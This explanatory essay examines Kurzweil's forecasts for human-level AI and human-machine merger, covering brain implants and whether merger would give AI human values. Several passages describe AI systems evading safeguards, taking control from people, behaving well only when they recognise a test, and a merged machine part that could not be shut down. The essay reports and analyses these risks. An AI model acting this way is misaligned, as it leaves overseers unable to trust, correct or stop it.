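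The two results are compatible. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a program can check, while Epoch's staff judged whether they would accept the work from a colleague. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when graders assess the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. A 50 percent success rate is also low for work that nobody checks. A 27-hour horizon is strong evidence of rapid progress, but it doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for 27 hours of any job.

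### How engineers got here without a brain model

Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, but developers create large language models, the systems in these tests, by training a neural network to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to make the correct word more likely. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer or that automatic checks confirm.

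Neuroscience is still far from the whole-brain models Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is only a first step towards a working model.

Kurzweil's date for human-level machines may therefore turn out right although his reason for it was wrong. Trend forecasters often say that they predict outcomes, not methods, which is a fair defence of his forecast for stand-alone machines but not of his forecast for merger. To attach artificial neurons to living ones, engineers must know what the living ones are signalling, and they can't learn this by training machines on text. If machines had become this capable through brain models, as he expected, the same research would have brought merger closer.

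### People with implants

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. Neuralink, a company Elon Musk co-founded, makes one with 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the part of the cortex that controls movement. The user imagines moving a hand, and software translates the firing of nearby neurons into the movement of a cursor. Neuralink reported that 12 people had implants by September 2025 and that 21 had enrolled in its trials by January 2026. The participants have severe paralysis and use the device to browse the web, play games and write.

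Neuralink measures its implant's speed with a game in which the user clicks on squares in a grid. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so hitting the correct square out of about 256 once a second is roughly 8 bits per second. Noland Arbaugh, the company's first user, reached that rate in 2024. Speech implants reach similar rates. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. With a large vocabulary, the software got about one word in four wrong.

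Doctors can implant Synchron's device, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, without opening the skull. They pass it up through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. Ten people had received it by 2025, and they use it mainly to select items on a screen, which is slower than steering a cursor freely. Kurzweil also wants to reach the brain through its blood vessels, but his nanobots would have to spread through the capillaries, which are far too narrow for Synchron's tube.

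Paradromics has reported the highest data rate, more than 200 bits per second, but the tests were in sheep. Its researchers played sounds to the animals and identified them from activity in the auditory cortex. In 2025 surgeons briefly placed the company's implant in a person during epilepsy surgery, and US regulators approved a first long-term trial for people who cannot speak.

Subsense, a start-up that Kurzweil advises, is closer to his plan. It wants to deliver nanoparticles to the brain through the nose, without surgery, so that a wearable device can use them to exchange signals with neurons. The particles would respond to outside signals but would not compute or steer themselves, so they are much simpler than nanobots. In 2025 the company was still doing preclinical research, the stage before human trials.

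### Does a limit of 10 bits per second matter?

Better electrodes may not make these devices much faster to use. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in something like a billion. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for video games, memory contests and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about the same rate, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

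This is a serious limit on implants that read a person's intentions. Arbaugh was already close to it, so a thousand times more electrodes would not let him choose a thousand times faster. The Paradromics result doesn't contradict the estimate, because the sheep were hearing sounds rather than choosing actions.

Kurzweil wants to use the connection differently, with artificial neurons taking part in thinking before the person reaches a decision. Parts of a brain can exchange much more information than the resulting behaviour carries. The two halves of the brain, for example, exchange signals over roughly 200 million nerve fibres, yet a person types at 10 bits per second. Bits also measure how many options a choice rules out, not how good it is, so a chess champion's move carries about as many bits as a beginner's. A merged person could therefore act much more intelligently than other people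 without acting any faster.

The estimate raises a problem for the merger, though. Zheng and Meister ask why a brain with billions of neurons working in parallel seems to pursue only one line of thought at a time. If the cause is how the brain organises thinking, attaching more neurons might not remove the bottleneck. The artificial part could still do a lot of work on its own, but the person would learn of it only through the same bottleneck, much as they now read a chatbot's answer.

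### Progress against his dates

Progress on stand-alone machines is broadly on track for the 2029 forecast. Three years before the deadline, they pass short Turing tests and complete some tasks that take skilled people more than a day. They are still worse than a good employee at open-ended work, and none has passed under the rules of the Kapor bet. If the current rate of improvement continues, they could get much better before the deadline.

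Merger is much further behind. Kurzweil expects people to connect their neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s, and has said he wants links in billions of places. Going from Neuralink's thousand or so electrodes to a billion links takes twenty doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate he observed for computers in 2005, that would take until about 2046. Stevenson and Kording found in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011) that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, twenty doublings would take about 140 years.

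A new method such as nanoparticles could break the trend, since one dose might reach a great many neurons at once. Capable AI might also help researchers design such a method sooner. But researchers would still have to show that it is safe in healthy people, who have much less reason than paralysed patients to accept the risks. Long-term harm takes years to appear, even if AI speeds up the design.

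## Whether merger answers the worries about AI risk

If separate machines keep improving faster than brain implants, people may live for years alongside machines more capable than they are before they can merge with them. Kurzweil agrees that such machines could be dangerous, but he expects merger to give them our values. Most writers on AI risk use terms that classify machines by different properties than "nonbiological intelligence" does.

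| Term | What it picks out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonbiological intelligence | The material: anything but living tissue | Ability and goals |
| Superintelligence | The level of ability: far above the best humans in nearly every field | Material and goals |
| Intelligence explosion | The speed of improvement, as smarter minds design still smarter ones | Whether those minds are machines or enhanced people |
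| Misaligned AI | The goals, which differ from what makers or users intend | Ability |

A chess program is nonbiological but fits none of the other descriptions. An enhanced person could become superintelligent and have terrible goals without being an AI.

### How much time people would have

The word "singularity" has a similar problem, because people use it in several senses. "Three Major Singularity Schools", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, distinguishes three of them. Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil in the "Accelerating Change" school, which holds that technology follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. Vinge's "Event Horizon" school holds that no one can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds exist, because a forecaster would need to be as smart as they are.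 Good and Yudkowsky belong to the "Intelligence Explosion" school, which expects each gain in intelligence to trigger more than one further gain, until progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

Yudkowsky thinks the three basic ideas support one another but their strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that such AI will neither speed up progress nor make it unpredictable. Kurzweil uses all three ideas. He bases his dates on trend curves, compares the Singularity to an event horizon, and expects machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles.

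Which school is right affects how much time people would have to merge with machines. If progress follows a smooth curve, people might have years to connect themselves to machines that are only somewhat ahead of them. In an intelligence explosion, a separate machine could go from human level to far beyond it before surgeons finished one clinical trial.

### Kurzweil's own account of the danger

Kurzweil, though known as an optimist, has written about these dangers for decades. In a talk on the risks of new technology, Kurzweil (2006) says that nanobots could protect people from engineered viruses, and that intelligent machines could protect them from hostile nanobots. He then asks what could protect people from a hostile intelligence greater than their own. He calls unfriendly AI, meaning AI without our values, "the most daunting challenge", and says people could do very little to stop such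 a system if it were smarter than them and wanted to destroy them.

In *Questions and Answers*, about his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that protection from a pathological AI would have to come from "a yet more intelligent AI". His imaginary interviewer compares this to the story of a world resting on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on forever. A smarter AI only helps if it is on our side, so at some point there has to be a separate reason to expect an AI to have good values.

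In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) raises two more worries. Military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligent AI, which may lead them to neglect safety. People also won't be able to fully understand most of a superintelligent system's decisions, even if it explains them. He considers "eliciting latent knowledge" a promising line of research, which tries to make an AI report what it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear.

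### The argument from shared values

Kurzweil also gives merger as a reason to expect AI to have good values. He argues in the 2005 book that many groups are developing AI, and that each new step must win acceptance in the market. He expects AI to become part of civilization's infrastructure and then of our bodies and brains, and concludes that "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

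Kurzweil admits that the strategy is vague and "certainly not foolproof", but he sees no workable technical alternative, because he argues that a greater intelligence will always find a way around a lesser one's safeguards. He advises strengthening liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now, so that future intelligence inherits them.

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replies that there is a technical alternative: engineers could design an AI that does not want to get around its safeguards. Kurzweil's plan depends on the same result, since a machine with our values would also not want to escape them. Kurzweil expects machines to pick up those values from the society around them, while Hibbard wants engineers to build them in and governments to regulate the work.

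Market acceptance does little to screen out machines with bad values. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of social media algorithms that choose what to show people to get the most clicks. He argues that such an algorithm can get more clicks by changing users' preferences, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. Researchers still dispute how much these systems have changed anyone's politics. But billions of people accepted the products without knowing what the algorithms were optimising, so their acceptance was not evidence that the goals were good. If Russell is right, users' values also adapted to the machine, when the machine should have adapted to theirs.

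### Machines would pull ahead first

Even on Kurzweil's schedule, merger comes too late to make the first superhuman machines safe. He expects separate machines to overtake us soon after 2029, but he doesn't expect the machine part of our own thinking to predominate until later in the 2030s. Implants are far behind his plan, so the gap could last much longer than he expected.

Very capable AI might shorten the gap by designing better brain interfaces. But letting a machine smarter than themselves design something to put in their heads would make sense only if people already had good reason to trust its goals.

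Since leaving Google in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has stressed how quickly copies of one model can share what each has learned. He concluded from this that digital intelligence may be a better form of intelligence than ours and could take control from us. Kurzweil finds the same ability encouraging because he expects people to gain it through merger, but until they do, only machines have it.

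Russell has also objected to merger as a defence. He suggests that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. To avoid that mistake, he proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. This approach could work without implants, and engineers could apply it before merger.

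### Being inside a body doesn't mean sharing its goals

A conversation in Kurzweil's 2005 book shows the trouble with his next step. He tells Molly, an imagined character from 2004, that about a hundred trillion microorganisms live in her digestive tract and that she could not survive without them. She replies that she also depends on her house and car for her well-being but doesn't count them as part of herself. Kurzweil concedes that it is reasonable for her to exclude the bacteria too. They are as deeply embedded in a body as any nanobot would be, yet they don't share their host's values.

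Someone else could also control the software inside a person's body. In another of the book's conversations, Charles Darwin points out that a hacker could reprogram the nanobots meant to defend people against hostile, self-replicating ones. Kurzweil agrees that "we'll have to be careful about that". Elsewhere he says governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains. A company that sends updates to an implant would have similar access. Putting a machine in someone's head increases its influence over that person without giving them any more control over it.

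The machine part might also think in ways its owner could not follow. In *We Are the Borg*, an American Scholar review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, the science writer Sam Kean notes that Kurzweil calls the "cognition" of IBM's Watson "quite alien to our own", and asks whether joining a brain to such a system would produce "an incoherent jumble". Engineers might solve this by translating between the two, but the person would then depend on the translation. Kurzweil says even the best Go player could not fully grasp a far stronger program's explanations without "a cybernetic enhancement". The enhancement would help only if its account of the program were trustworthy.

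A device with no goals of its own would be much safer. If an implant only added memory, for example, and the person still used it according to their existing desires, the merged mind would plausibly have that person's values. Kurzweil's argument works better for additions like this than for the independent intelligence he describes, which redesigns itself and does most of the thinking.

### Whose values?

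In his best-known objection to "it will be us", Hibbard asks, "But which of us?" He answers that it will be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later "if they allow it". He points out that one could use the same argument to defend leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since we built and control those too. He expects that without regulation, gaps in intelligence between people will become wider than the gap between people and their pets, while people keep all their competitive instincts.

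Kurzweil answers the general worry about inequality by arguing that new technology is expensive only while it works badly. In 2005 he said that a technology took about a decade to go from an unaffordable early version to a refined and very cheap one, and predicted that this would fall to two or three years by about 2025. But even a short delay matters a great deal if capacity grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, someone three years ahead has eight times the capacity of those behind. The gap would be even larger at the start, because Kurzweil expects the first people to connect to the cloud to gain thousands of times the capacity of their biological brains. For two or three years they would have that advantage over everyone still waiting, and they could use the time to make sure nobody caught up.

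Merging with AI would make a tyrant more capable, but it wouldn't improve his values or anyone else's. Kurzweil came close to granting this in 2024, when he wrote that AI will enhance our intelligence "regardless of our values" and that people should therefore work to distribute its powers broadly, which is a sensible policy.

People who build separate machines face the same question, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, puts as "aligned to whose values?" in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). Russell suggests that a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences and, as a starting point, give everyone equal weight. An implant that served only its owner would not help settle conflicts between owners.

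### When most of the mind is a machine

Merger could begin well, with a machine part that serves its owner's values, but Kurzweil expects that part to keep growing while the biological part stays the same. In 2024 he asked where human decision-making will be "when our own thoughts largely use nonbiological systems", but did not answer. He recommended that people stop relying on the "unstable distinction between humans and AI" and concentrate on making AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's well-being, which is the problem merger was supposed to help with.

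The biological part wouldn't necessarily lose control just because it was small. The hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger and thirst, weighs only a few grams, yet it can redirect the whole brain towards finding food. Some reasoning about AI also favours Kurzweil. According to MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, almost any superintelligent machine would try to keep its original goals, since it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. A machine part that began with its owner's values might therefore protect them through each redesign, but it would then also protect any mistakes in its first version of those values.

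Kurzweil doesn't expect people's characters to stay fixed. In his 2005 book, Molly's counterpart from 2104 says that because she is nonbiological she can change who she is "quite readily", and can combine her thoughts with someone else's to create a merged identity. People could then edit their values. Kurzweil also predicts that the era of mixed minds will eventually give way to a "postbiological" one. He writes only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential" in that era.

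### Would the enhanced person still be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether people would survive merging with machines. In a passage that Fortune reprints, she argues that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". On her view, people who enhanced themselves could end their own lives without knowing it. She thinks this could happen even if microchips can support consciousness, so showing that the enhanced person is conscious and happy wouldn't answer her objection.

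Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern that continues through time. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond. By his account, some of a neuron's proteins last only minutes or hours. If a person survives the replacement of these proteins, survival can't depend on keeping the same material, and replacing neurons with circuits need not be fatal.

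Kurzweil's own example of a copy made while he slept is a problem for this view, since the copy would have his pattern without being him. He also says that a person's pattern changes "slowly and in a continuum", but the merger he describes would add thousands of brains' worth of capacity in a few years, changing the pattern far more than ordinary ageing does. He could reply that the old pattern carries on inside the larger one, but it would be a tiny part of the whole, and it isn't obvious that the whole would be the same person.

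Settling this dispute would not tell us whether the enhanced person would share our values. Parents often pass on their values to their children, so a successor could share ours even if Schneider is right that it would be a different person. People can also lose their values while remaining the same person, for example when they join a cult or leave a religion, so an enhanced person who is still you might not want what you want now.

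### "It did not come from Mars"

Kurzweil described merger more loosely in November 2026. Asked by Fortune whether people can and should merge their brains with AI, he said that people have already put language and purpose into a machine. "It did not come from Mars," he said. "We created that." He called this "a way of us expanding who we are". Fortune notes that he advises Subsense, the brain-interface start-up, but his answer doesn't require a brain interface and would also cover a person typing to a chatbot.

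He had begun to move in this direction in 2024. The 2005 argument relied on both where AI came from and its place inside our brains. In the 2024 article, he drops the point about brains and argues that AI will reflect our values because it is emerging from "a deeply integrated economic infrastructure" and because we are "already a human-machine civilization".

This version has the advantage of describing something that exists. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they pick up a great deal about what people value. A machine that understands human values is easier to direct towards them than one that doesn't. But understanding a value is different from acting on it. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argues that a machine could know its plan was causing problems for people and carry on, because avoiding them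 was not part of its goal. His book gives the reverse example of criminologists, who study criminals without becoming criminals.

Companies now have to judge this for particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about known misalignment and severe misalignment that the company's tests may have missed. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

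In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's report, so they were judging Anthropic's evidence and did not show that the models are misaligned.

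The models in that report meet every condition of Kurzweil's looser sense of merger. People made them, trained them on human language, and put them to work throughout the economy. The reviewers' worries suggest that this isn't enough to give a machine our values. The term "nonbiological" also doesn't distinguish a model that shares its makers' goals from one that only appears to.

### Minds that are part human

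Writers on AI risk usually treat people, who have values, as separate from the machines that may or may not serve those values. Kurzweil's term also covers minds that are part human and part machine, which would complicate some proposals for safe AI. Russell, for example, wants machines to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. In a merged person, the machine part would help to produce the behaviour it was learning from. If it nudged the person towards choices that were easier to satisfy, as Russell says social media algorithms do, the person's behaviour would seem to confirm that it was serving them well.

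People can shut down a misbehaving chatbot without hurting its users. After a merger, if most of someone's memories and thoughts were in the machine part of their mind, shutting it down could destroy most of that person, and they would presumably have a legal right to object.
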